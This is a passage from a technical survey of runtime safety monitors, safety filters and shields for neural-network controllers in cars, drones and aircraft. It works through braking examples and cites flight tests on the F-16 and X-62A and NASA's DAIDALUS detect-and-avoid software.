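ModelPlex can also generate a monitor that checks the car's motion. If the car brakes for 0.1 s from 15 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 14.4 m/s. A measured speed of 14.6 m/s means the brakes are delivering only 4 m/s², so the safety proof no longer applies. A check on commands would miss this broken assumption. However, the monitor detects the problem only after the brakes have underperformed, and the fallback relies on the same brakes, so the engineer needs to allow some spare distance. Real measurements never match a model exactly, so the model has to allow for a range of disturbances.

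A NASA team took a more general approach and proved a rule for the whole switching design. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, used the theorem prover PVS, to which NASA researchers had added differential dynamic logic. Their model repeats a choice. If a switching condition M holds, the untrusted controller runs, and the monitor checks M again within τ seconds. Otherwise the fallback runs. To show that this loop always keeps a safety limit S, an engineer picks a condition G from which the fallback can take over and proves three statements:

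- at the start, S is true, and so is M or G;
- if the untrusted controller runs for at most τ seconds after a successful check, S is still true, and so is M or G;
- if the fallback starts when G is true, S stays true however long it runs.

In the running example, S means that the distance is never negative, G means that the car can still stop, and M is the switching condition above. The proof uses only one fact about the network, which is that it cannot accelerate the car at more than 2 m/s².

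Slagel and colleagues tried the rule on a vehicle that starts at rest in front of a wall and can accelerate and brake equally hard. They found the limit on the time between checks only because they could not complete the proof without it. If the wall is 50 m away and the vehicle can accelerate and brake at up to 2 m/s², the limit is 5 s. In that time the vehicle can cover 25 m and reach 10 m/s, and it then needs the remaining 25 m to stop.

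The team's follow-up, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, adds a rule for returning control to the network. The fallback stays in charge while a further condition N holds, and the engineer must prove that M is true whenever N is false, so the monitor never returns control to a network it would have to override at once. In one example, a drone must stay inside a circular airspace, and its fallback turns it at a fixed rate until it faces the centre, then flies it straight there. The drone therefore needs a warning zone inside the boundary, as wide as two turning radii plus the distance it can fly between checks. At 20 m/s and about 29 degrees per second, the turning radius is 40 m, so the zone must be 90 m wide with checks every 0.5 s and 82 m wide with checks every 0.1 s. Faster checking helps much less here than it does for the car, because the turn takes up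 most of the zone's width.

The article's formula for one drone following another appears to contain an error. Suppose the drones fly at between 5 and 15 m/s, the follower can brake at 5 m/s², and they must stay 10 m apart. With continuous checking, the printed formula correctly gives a switching distance of 20 m. With checks every second, it gives 17.5 m. The follower would actually need 30 m, because it could close in by another 10 m before the monitor reacts. The proof itself may well be sound, since PVS checks the formulas in its own files, not those in the article. The discrepancy is a good reason to generate a monitor from the proof instead of copying it from a publication.

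### Checking the fallback's plan in flight

A trusted fallback can be hard to build. A single car can brake, but a dozen drones in a confined space may need a coordinated manoeuvre that nobody can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove the fallback correct by having a decision module check each of the fallback's plans before the vehicle depends on it.

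In every cycle, the untrusted controller proposes one command, and the fallback extends it into a plan that ends in a permanently safe state. The decision module simulates this plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the proposed command. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the module discards the new plan and continues with the one it stored earlier.

Suppose the car in the running example is 21 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s, and the network commands acceleration for 0.1 s. The fallback generates a plan to accelerate for 0.1 s, then brake to a stop. The plan needs 20.8 m, so the module accepts it. One cycle later the car is 19.5 m away at 15.2 m/s, and the network again commands acceleration. The new plan would need 21.3 m, so the module rejects it and carries out the rest of the old plan, which is to brake.

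The safety proof is a short induction. The vehicle starts with a safe plan, and the module only replaces a safe plan with another safe one, so the vehicle always has a safe plan to follow. Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the untrusted controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: its commands never lead into a trap, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module identifies that plan as safe. This second theorem matters because a module that rejected every command would also be safe.

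In Mehmood and colleagues' first case study, 12 simulated robots started on a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each had to reach the opposite side. Both controllers solved optimisation problems, which the researchers deliberately stopped early so that the answers were sometimes unsafe. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7. In a variant with seven robots, the module allowed for sensor errors or disturbances by computing reachable sets, which took about two milliseconds.

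The second study used a detailed simulation of F-16 fighters that flew towards each other from points around a circle. The main controller flew each aircraft straight across, and the fallback used an early set of ACAS Xu networks, which later turned out to be unsafe even with two aircraft. The module had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 ft apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
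|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the networks alone forced much larger detours. The result with 15 aircraft is impressive because the state has 240 variables, far more than the closed-loop verifiers in the previous section can handle. However, the simulation assumed ideal conditions, with no wind or sensor error and one module that knew every aircraft's plan. Computing time would also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor could look only about seven seconds ahead for 15 aircraft in each two-second cycle. The aircraft needed almost two minutes to cross the circle at 807 ft/s. If the module ran out of time, it would keep the aircraft safe by following the stored plan, but they might never reach their destinations.

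### How often the network gets to drive

A monitor that constantly overrides the network makes the network pointless. Miller and colleagues compared three switching rules in simulation. Two predicted future states, one by simulating sample paths and the other by computing a reachable set. For the third, they trained a neural network to decide when to switch. This network earned one point for each step the untrusted controller was in control and received a penalty for breaking the safety limit. They set the penalty so high (about 1,500 points in a run of 400 steps) that no amount of extra use of the untrusted controller could make up for a violation.

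The table shows the share of time the untrusted controller was in charge in the version of each scenario used to train the learned rule.

| Scenario | Sample paths | Reachable set | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 70% | 12% | 54% |
| Vehicle following another around a circle | 69% | 36% | 53% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52% | 78% | 53% |
| Aircraft following another among obstacles | 66% | 65% | 89% |
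| Four vehicles following a leader | not reported | 54% | 47% |

No rule was best in every scenario. The learned rule did much better than the reachable-set rule in three scenarios and worse in the other two. The path-sampling rule often let the untrusted controller run for plenty of time, but it let the follower get too close in two further versions of the car scenario, and the reachable-set rule also failed in one of them. For the car scenario, Miller and colleagues based both look-ahead rules on the states from which the fallback can recover. This approach is provably safe if the car starts in such a state and the computed set contains every path, so the reachable-set rule's failed run probably began outside those states.

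The learned rule never broke the limit, including in 100 randomised runs of each scenario. Miller and colleagues prove that the best possible rule under their penalty is safe if any safe rule exists, but training doesn't guarantee that a network finds that rule. They picked their networks from those that had been safe in test runs. A hundred runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, so the learned rule is an untrusted component. But for the four followers it took only 6 milliseconds per decision, while the reachable set took 876. A car at 15 m/s whose monitor needed 876 milliseconds would have to brake at 37 m.

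### Fallbacks in flight

The monitor with the best operational record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has protected human pilots on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

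Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, and the difference is probably one later rescue. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. The U.S. Air Force reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure over 103 flights before the system entered service.

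Hobbs and colleagues give the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make them do so. The designers therefore had test pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these flights they concluded that a pull-up would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

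This record shows that a simple monitor with a simple fallback can save lives over years of service. But avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding the ground, which doesn't move and which the aircraft has a map of. A version that also prevents mid-air collisions did well in flight tests in 2017, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* says that several years later it still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft.

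In the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, machine learning flies the aircraft and a human is the fallback. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The system dates from the 1990s, and the engineers left it unchanged when they installed machine learning in 2022. They could then revise the new software quickly. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In mock dogfights, the X-62A came within 2,000 ft of a crewed F-16, and the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the software. The automatic trips may still have intervened,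 and how often they did would be a better measure of how much the flights depended on them.

Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the school tested rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights in which the software intercepted a live target 27 times, steering by data from the aircraft's own sensor.

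Cofer describes a Collins Aerospace demonstration in which a network taxis an aircraft by camera. By default, the system uses a monitor based on satellite positioning. It switches to conventional image processing if satellite positioning fails or becomes less accurate than image processing, and to inertial sensors if neither is available. At half the speed, the aircraft needs only a quarter of the distance to stop, so slowing down first gives the network time to recover from a bad estimate. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps to decide when the aircraft can return to normal speed. The team used formal specifications to generate both the software that chooses between monitors and responses and a proof that the software is correct.

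### When the fallback is the danger

The car's fallback of stopping in its lane is safe if the only hazard is ahead, but on a motorway it creates a hazard for traffic behind. Suppose the car stops just beyond a bend, and a driver comes round the bend at 30 m/s and first sees it from 100 m away. If the driver reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s², the two cars collide at more than 15 m/s. The fallback would pass every test with only one car and one obstacle, and the monitor's log would record a successful intervention even when the stop led to a crash.

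The usual remedy is to give the vehicle several fallbacks, such as stopping on the hard shoulder if it is free, or slowing down gradually while it looks for a safe place to stop. Each fallback needs its own set of recoverable states, and the decision module needs a rule for choosing between them, which can be awkward. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. A design that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by crossing the geofence. Sometimes it is better not to intervene at all. For example, Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow to pull up safely.

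Faults that affect the monitor and the network together are harder to notice. Suppose both use the same distance sensor, which reads 10 m too far, so it reports an obstacle 20 m away as 30 m away. With a half-second cycle, the monitor requires 29.1 m, so it lets the network accelerate. At the next check it brakes fully, but the car hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. At impact, the monitor's data still show 10 m of clear road. No switching condition can prevent this, because the condition was satisfied when the monitor let the car accelerate.

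Separate sensors help, but they are not always as independent as they look. In the taxiing demonstration, image processing corrects the satellite position, and the inertial estimate starts from whichever of the other two is better, so an error in one can spread to the others. Engineers also check that each component is still sending data and that its values are plausible. These checks catch a sensor that has stopped sending data more easily than one whose errors are plausible. Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation system it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. If a car relies on a learned component to detect obstacles, its monitor needs another way to detect them, which is the idea behind a design called Perception Simplex.

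## Correcting unsafe commands instead of switching

A monitor with a fallback can only accept the network's command or replace it with the fallback's, so a car that needs to slow down slightly may brake as hard as it can. A safety filter, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it, instead outputs a safe command as close as possible to the network's. The four main kinds of filter differ in how they determine which commands are safe.

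### Control barrier functions

Like a barrier certificate, a *control barrier function* h is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. But a certificate is tied to one controller, while a control barrier function only requires that, in every safe state, some available command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. While h is large it may fall quickly, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. It therefore never becomes negative.

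In every cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Among the commands u that the actuators can deliver and that satisfy the condition above, it picks the one that minimises (u − u_desired)². *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) gives the problem in this form, which is the usual one. For most vehicle models the condition is linear in u, so a computer can solve the problem quickly.

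For the car in the running example, a suitable h is the spare distance, d − v²/(2B). It changes at the rate −v(1 + a/B), where a is the acceleration, so the condition becomes

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1)

At 40 m and 15 m/s, h is 21.25 m. With α = 0.5 per second, the right-hand side is −1.75, so the car must brake at 1.75 m/s² or more. With α = 1 per second, the filter allows acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s². The car's limit is 2 m/s², so the filter does not intervene.

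If the network keeps commanding full acceleration and the filter updates continuously, braking with α = 0.5 builds up to about 3.6 m/s² after two and a half seconds and then eases off. With α = 1, the filter intervenes less than a tenth of a second later than with α = 0.5, but braking peaks at about 4.9 m/s². A larger α delays the correction and makes it stronger.

Early braking also helps when the model is wrong. If the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s², the car with α = 0.5 still stops, because the filter never needs more than 3.6 m/s². The car with α = 1 hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. The proof assumes 6 m/s², so it covers neither case.

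A filter can also leave a vehicle stuck. If the network keeps commanding the car to drive straight at a parked lorry, the closest safe command is always to brake, and the car will wait there until the lorry moves. Some other part of the system has to detect this and plan a way round.

### When no command is safe enough

The method fails if the engineer picks the wrong h. The obvious choice, h = d, fails because its rate of change is −v, which an acceleration command cannot change immediately. The 2026 dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes this problem for any h that the command influences only through higher derivatives.

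A more tempting mistake is to require a one-second gap, h = d − v × 1 s. At a distance of 15 m and a speed of 15 m/s, h is zero, and keeping it from falling further would take braking of 15 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 6 m/s². Two sound rules can also conflict. If the obstacle ahead requires braking of at least 1.75 m/s² and a rule protecting a close follower allows at most 1 m/s², the filter cannot find a command that satisfies both.

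A solver may also stop without an answer when one exists, and the software must distinguish this from cases where no safe command exists. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for problems with one linear safety condition and a separate limit on each command. Its procedure finds the best values for n commands in at most 2n steps, or eight for a drone with four motors. This makes the computing time predictable, but there may still be no safe command to find.

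The *backup set method* avoids such states by counting a state as safe only if a simple backup controller could stop the vehicle, or bring it to another permanently safe state, within a fixed time. Switching monitors use the same test. Because the backup controller respects the actuator limits, at least one safe command is always available.

Gacsi and colleagues applied this in simulation to a car whose left and right wheels have different grip. Full braking on both sides could spin the car, while equal braking forces would lengthen the stop. Their filter allows rotation within bounds to shorten the stop. It assumes that the driver's steering angle changes slowly.

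Sampling can make the simple car filter unsafe, because the computer holds each command for a whole cycle. With α = 2, the condition allows an acceleration of up to 2 m/s² at a distance of 28.75 m and a speed of 15 m/s. After half a second at that acceleration, h has dropped from 10 m to −0.33 m, and the car can no longer stop in time. A smaller α or a shorter cycle would prevent this, as would the condition from the car's proof, which requires a distance of at least 29.1 m.

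### Flight tests on a fighter jet

In September 2024, engineers tested a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A, the US Air Force's modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, believe it was the first filter based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. It uses a backup manoeuvre, but it replaces the optimisation with a weighted average:

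command = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant, so it is close to 0 far from the limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. In the running example with β = 0.1 per metre, if the network commands 2 m/s², the car would accelerate at about 1 m/s² with 21.25 m to spare and brake at about 2.9 m/s² with 5 m to spare. Averaging takes much less computation for a model with many variables, but it alters some commands that were already safe.

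The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn away from the geofence. The filter combined all the limits by taking the smallest margin, so this one manoeuvre had to satisfy every limit at once. This removes the risk of conflicting rules but can leave little margin. In one test with a 4 g limit, the aircraft banked at 75 degrees alongside the fence, and holding altitude at that angle takes about 3.9 g.

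The aircraft completed all 14 test points over five flights while a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. It stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 ft in the altitude test and never crossed the geofence. It exceeded the g-limit by fractions of a g because the engineers had capped the command and used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to it. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to. The filter also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. The tests did not include a learned controller, whose commands might change faster than a pilot's.

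### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

When nobody can write down a good h, *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* can compute one. It treats control as a game against an opponent who chooses everything the controller cannot, such as wind or the exact strength of the brakes. The value of a state is the smallest margin the vehicle will ever have from there if both sides play perfectly. The states with a value of zero or more form the largest set the vehicle can be guaranteed to stay in.

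If the brakes in the running example may deliver anything from 4 to 6 m/s², the opponent always picks 4, so the car is safe at 15 m/s only if it is at least 28.1 m away. For harder problems, a program divides the states into a grid and gives each point its present margin. It then repeatedly lowers each value to the best that the controller can guarantee one step later, until the values stop changing. During operation, the filter intervenes only if a command would take the vehicle out of the safe set.

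The grid also limits the method. With 100 values for each variable, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 points. Six variables need a trillion, and the eight-variable aircraft model in the F-16 tests would need ten thousand trillion. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put the practical limit at six continuous variables. A neural network can approximate the values for larger systems, but doing so loses the guarantee. The exact method suits vehicles whose models have few variables and whose disturbances could be as bad as those an opponent would choose.

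### Predictive safety filters

In each cycle, a *predictive safety filter* searches for a complete plan that obeys the equations of motion, stays within every limit and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. It picks the plan whose first command is closest to the network's. It doesn't need a map of the safe set. If the solver finds no plan in time, the vehicle follows the rest of the previous plan. Black-Box Simplex has the same fallback but never adjusts the network's command.

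A car is 25 m from the obstacle and travelling at 15 m/s, with decisions every half second. It would need 29.1 m to stop if it first accelerated at 2 m/s² for half a second, and 26.25 m if it held its speed, so neither command is safe. Braking at 0.92 m/s² for that half second leaves just enough room, so the filter sends that command. The car must then brake fully until it stops.

This method suits vehicles with many state variables or changing surroundings, if the computer can solve the planning problem in every cycle. The stored plan depends on an accurate forecast. If a pedestrian unexpectedly steps onto the planned path, both the stored plan and the new one may be useless.

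### Shields for discrete decisions

A *shield* filters decisions made from a list of options, such as changing lane or staying in it. A program computes the shield from a temporal-logic rule and a finite-state model by solving a game between the controller and its surroundings.

For example, suppose a car drives on a road divided into cells. At each step, it can change its speed by one, then moves as many cells as its speed. With a speed of 2 and no free cells ahead, it will crash, since even after braking it moves one cell. The program that computes the shield marks this state as lost. It also marks the state with a speed of 3 and two free cells, because even braking leads to the first lost state. Working backwards, it finds that a car with a speed of 2 and five free cells must not accelerate. When no more states can be marked, the remaining actions form the shield, which blocks an action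 only if that action could make safety impossible to guarantee.

If the rule involves time, such as "no second lane change within three steps", the program adds a counter to the state. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) study rules about speed, acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Calculating jerk takes four successive positions, so the shield must remember three and combine them with the next. They prove that the shield never needs to remember more than k positions for a rule about the k-th derivative, and that some rules require all k.

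Memory makes the game grow quickly. On a grid of about 470 by 120 cells, solving for all the limits at once took 48 seconds and 2.5 GB. Solving for the simpler limits first, and discarding states that failed them, took 19 seconds and less than 1 GB. On a slightly longer grid, the all-at-once method timed out after one minute, while the step-by-step method took 24 seconds. With a higher top speed and looser limits, neither method finished. An engineer would also have to show that the grid covers every motion of the real vehicle.

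Barrier functions can enforce some timed rules without a grid. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses a sequence of them to make simulated robots meet requirements such as reaching a moving target in time, even while the robots are still learning.

### Learning with a filter in place

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and improves its *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. Without protection, the agent has to crash to learn which actions cause crashes. A shield can hide unsafe actions from the agent or replace them after the agent has chosen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a version that also penalises the agent for each unsafe choice, even though the vehicle never carries it out. The final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield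 has to stay on after training.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shielded and unshielded agents crossing a slippery grid that contains lava. With shields that tolerated a 1% or 0.1% risk, agents earned high rewards early in training and committed few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), researchers switched a shield off after 1,000 episodes. Phasing the shield out gradually led to far fewer violations than training without one, but did not prevent them all.

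*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent can come to depend on its filter. In the running example at 40 m with α = 0.5, the car brakes at 1.75 m/s² whether the network commands 0 or 2 m/s². Both commands earn the same reward, so the reward does not train the network to brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes training with the filter as part of the environment, as here, from training with it as part of the policy, so that the learned policy is itself safe.

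A policy's dependence on the filter does no harm if the filter always stays on. Oh and colleagues proved that training with a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. They call a filter perfect if it changes a command only when the vehicle would otherwise leave the largest possible safe set. The best policy learned this way, used with the same filter, performs as well as the best policy that never breaks the limit.

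They tested imperfect filters on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. One filter, which simulated each command followed by a stop, allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Another, based on a neural approximation of the safe set, allowed some violations, but fewer than the two methods without a filter. Final rewards with the filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. In the circling task, the first filter also sped up learning, probably because the robot lost less time to crashes. Forecasts for a real robot would be less accurate than those in the simulation.

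*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. If the filter's search finds no safe action, a learned fallback takes over, so neither layer has a safety proof.

### Shields that learn about the vehicle

A shield that assumes the worst brakes and the steepest slope keeps a vehicle safe but slow. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) loosen the shield's restrictions as measurements come in. Their train must stop before a fixed point, and its condition for accelerating is the same as the car's. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The proof holds for any bounds on θ and φ. If θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.8 m/s², a brake command of 6 m/s² guarantees only 4 m/s² of deceleration, and a stop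 from 15 m/s takes up to 28.1 m. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.95 and lower the bound on φ to 0.2 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration is 5.5 m/s² and the stop takes at most 20.5 m.

Noisy measurements can produce a wrong bound, so every update uses part of a fixed risk budget. If the model is right, a budget of one in ten million per episode means the chance of any crash in 10,000 episodes is at most one in a thousand.

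| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The shielded agents never crashed during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed shield. In the bridge task, a fixed shield causes deadlock because it never gets information about where the bridge is, so it never lets the robot cross. Shielding added at most 15% to training time. Of the 32 statements to prove, 27 needed little or no human help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could prove the other five in under an hour.

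Other adaptive shields learn more of the model but offer weaker guarantees. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) describes a shield that infers changes in friction, mass or gravity from recent motion. It predicts the result of several candidate actions, allows for prediction error, and rejects those that look unsafe. If they all look unsafe, it carries out the least bad one. In simulation, the shield reduced violations and increased running time by 5% to 45%.

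Its theorem limits only the average share of steps with a violation. That share is at most 2% with the 2% error rate used in the experiments, provided a safe candidate is always available. For a vehicle making ten decisions a second, this would still allow one violation every five seconds on average, so the theorem cannot replace a hard limit.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each unknown probability and builds the shield for the worst values in each range. If the ranges are right, the rule holds with at least the required probability. More samples make the shield less restrictive, but they still have to be collected. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield during training, and the agent sometimes has to explore actions that the shield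 does not yet allow, which reduces safety.

An assumption about the surroundings can also fail outright and make the agent's goal unreachable. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that detects this during operation and automatically rewrites the specification, weakening the goals only when necessary. The paper tests the method on a mine pump and an Atari game. An engineer using it on a vehicle would want to be sure that no repair could weaken the safety limit.

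### Filtering or switching

The table shows what different designs do with the car at 25 m and 15 m/s if the network keeps commanding full acceleration. All of them decide every half second.

| Design | First half second | Second half second |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to full braking | brake at 6 m/s² | brake at 6 m/s² |
| Barrier function, α = 0.5 | brake at 4.8 m/s² | brake at 4.9 m/s² |
| Barrier function, α = 1 | brake at 3.5 m/s² | brake at 4.5 m/s² |
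| Predictive filter | brake at 0.9 m/s² | brake at 6 m/s² |

The predictive filter makes the smallest correction at first but subjects passengers to the most abrupt change half a second later. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes shields that wait until the agent is about to do something unsafe, because they keep it safe but may force it into a poor course of action. A barrier function spreads the correction out, but it intervenes at distances where a switching monitor would not yet override the network.

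A filter usually requires more proof than a switching design. For a switching design, an engineer must show that the fallback works from every state in which it might take over, and that the monitor hands over in time. For a filter that solves an optimisation problem, the engineer must show that every safe state has at least one permitted command, and that the solver finds one before the cycle ends, which makes the solver part of the trusted software. If the solver cannot meet that standard, the car still needs a simple fallback behind the filter, such as full braking, and a monitor that switches to it while there is room to stop.

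## Keeping aircraft and drones apart

Most of the examples so far involve a stationary obstacle, but other aircraft move, and an aeroplane cannot stop to let them pass. Aviation therefore separates aircraft in successive layers. Before take-off, operators or controllers change flight plans that conflict. In the air, aircraft stay *well clear* of each other, meaning far enough apart that nobody has to manoeuvre in a hurry. If that fails, a collision avoidance system such as ACAS X gives last-moment advice to prevent a near mid-air collision.

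Drone traffic management provides the first layer of separation by reserving airspace. Suppose a drone needs a minute to fly a 900 m leg at 15 m/s. If it may run half a minute early or late, its operator reserves the corridor for two minutes, and a computer rejects any other plan that overlaps the reservation in both space and time. This works only for aircraft that file plans and roughly keep to them, so it doesn't prevent conflicts with a light aircraft that never filed a plan or a drone delayed several minutes by a headwind.

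### The well-clear volume

A pilot can judge by eye whether another aircraft is too close, but an unmanned aircraft needs a formula. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) gives the usual one for large unmanned aircraft and traffic that transmits its position. Two aircraft are no longer well clear if all of these conditions hold:

- at their present speed and course, they will pass within 4,000 ft of each other horizontally;
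- their modified time to approach is 35 seconds or less;
- they are within 450 ft of each other vertically.

The modified time to approach is

τ = (D² − r²)/(r·ṙ)

where r is the horizontal distance, ṙ is the rate at which it changes (negative when the aircraft approach each other), and D is 4,000 ft. If two aircraft meet head-on at the same altitude, 12,000 ft apart and closing at 300 ft/s, τ is 35.6 s. One second later they are 11,700 ft apart and τ is 34.4 s, so they are no longer well clear.

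The simpler measure, distance divided by closing speed, works badly when aircraft approach slowly. By that measure, two aircraft 4,100 ft apart and closing at 10 ft/s would have 410 seconds left, although a small turn could bring them together much sooner. Their modified time is only 20 seconds, because it reaches zero at 4,000 ft instead of at collision. The protected volume grows with closing speed. It extends to about 5,000 ft in a head-on encounter at 50 ft/s, 11,850 ft at 300 ft/s and 28,600 ft at 800 ft/s.

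### From a definition to forbidden headings

NASA's DAIDALUS software applies this definition in flight. According to NASA, one part checks whether two aircraft are well clear and computes when they will stop being well clear if neither manoeuvres. Another part finds manoeuvres that would keep them well clear, and a third sets the alert level. DO-365, the US standard for detect-and-avoid systems on larger unmanned aircraft, includes DAIDALUS in an appendix.

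To guide the remote pilot, the software predicts what would happen at each possible heading, speed and climb rate. The values that would bring the aircraft too close together form *bands*, which the pilot should avoid. The table shows the bands for a head-on encounter at equal altitude, with both aircraft flying at 150 ft/s. In this simplified example, turns and climbs take effect at once.

| Distance | Forbidden turns | Forbidden climb or descent rates |
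|---|---|---|
| 20,000 ft | less than 23° either way | less than about 1,000 ft/min |
| 15,000 ft | less than 31° either way | less than about 2,600 ft/min |

When the aircraft are 20,000 ft apart, they have about 27 seconds before they reach the 11,850 ft boundary. To be 450 ft higher or lower by then, the unmanned aircraft has to climb or descend at about 1,000 ft/min. It could also turn by an angle θ, in which case the aircraft will pass at a distance of r·sin(θ/2), where r is their current separation. That distance exceeds 4,000 ft once θ is more than 23°. If every option lies inside a band, DAIDALUS computes *recovery bands*, which NASA describes as guidance for becoming well clear again in time while keeping a minimum separation.

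NASA researchers used the theorem prover PVS to show that the algorithms correctly implement their definitions. They also proved that, under several variants of the well-clear definition, when both aircraft fly straight, an alert never disappears and returns, lasts at least until the closest approach, and only becomes more severe as the aircraft converge. These properties are easy to get wrong. *Formal Analysis of Extended Well-Clear Boundaries for Unmanned Aircraft* (2016) describes alerting logic that behaved unexpectedly. Formal analysis found the cause, and the US standards organisation adopted the resulting correction.

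The proofs do not guarantee separation, because the other aircraft may turn after the prediction. They also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the Java and C++ programs round their results. DAIDALUS can use only the positions it receives. *GURU* (2026), for example, uses DAIDALUS to steer simulated aircraft around airborne debris, but the surrounding software has to forecast where the fragments will go.

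### Small drones and flights beyond sight

ACAS sXu is the member of the ACAS X family for small drones. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it with the FAA, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* says the system avoids both crewed aircraft and other drones, and accounts for obstacles and terrain. A small drone often flies too low to escape by descending. The proofs for the airliner version of ACAS X don't cover this situation, since their model contains no ground. ASTM International (2023) names ACAS sXu as the intended reference architecture for F3442, its detect-and-avoid standard for drones.

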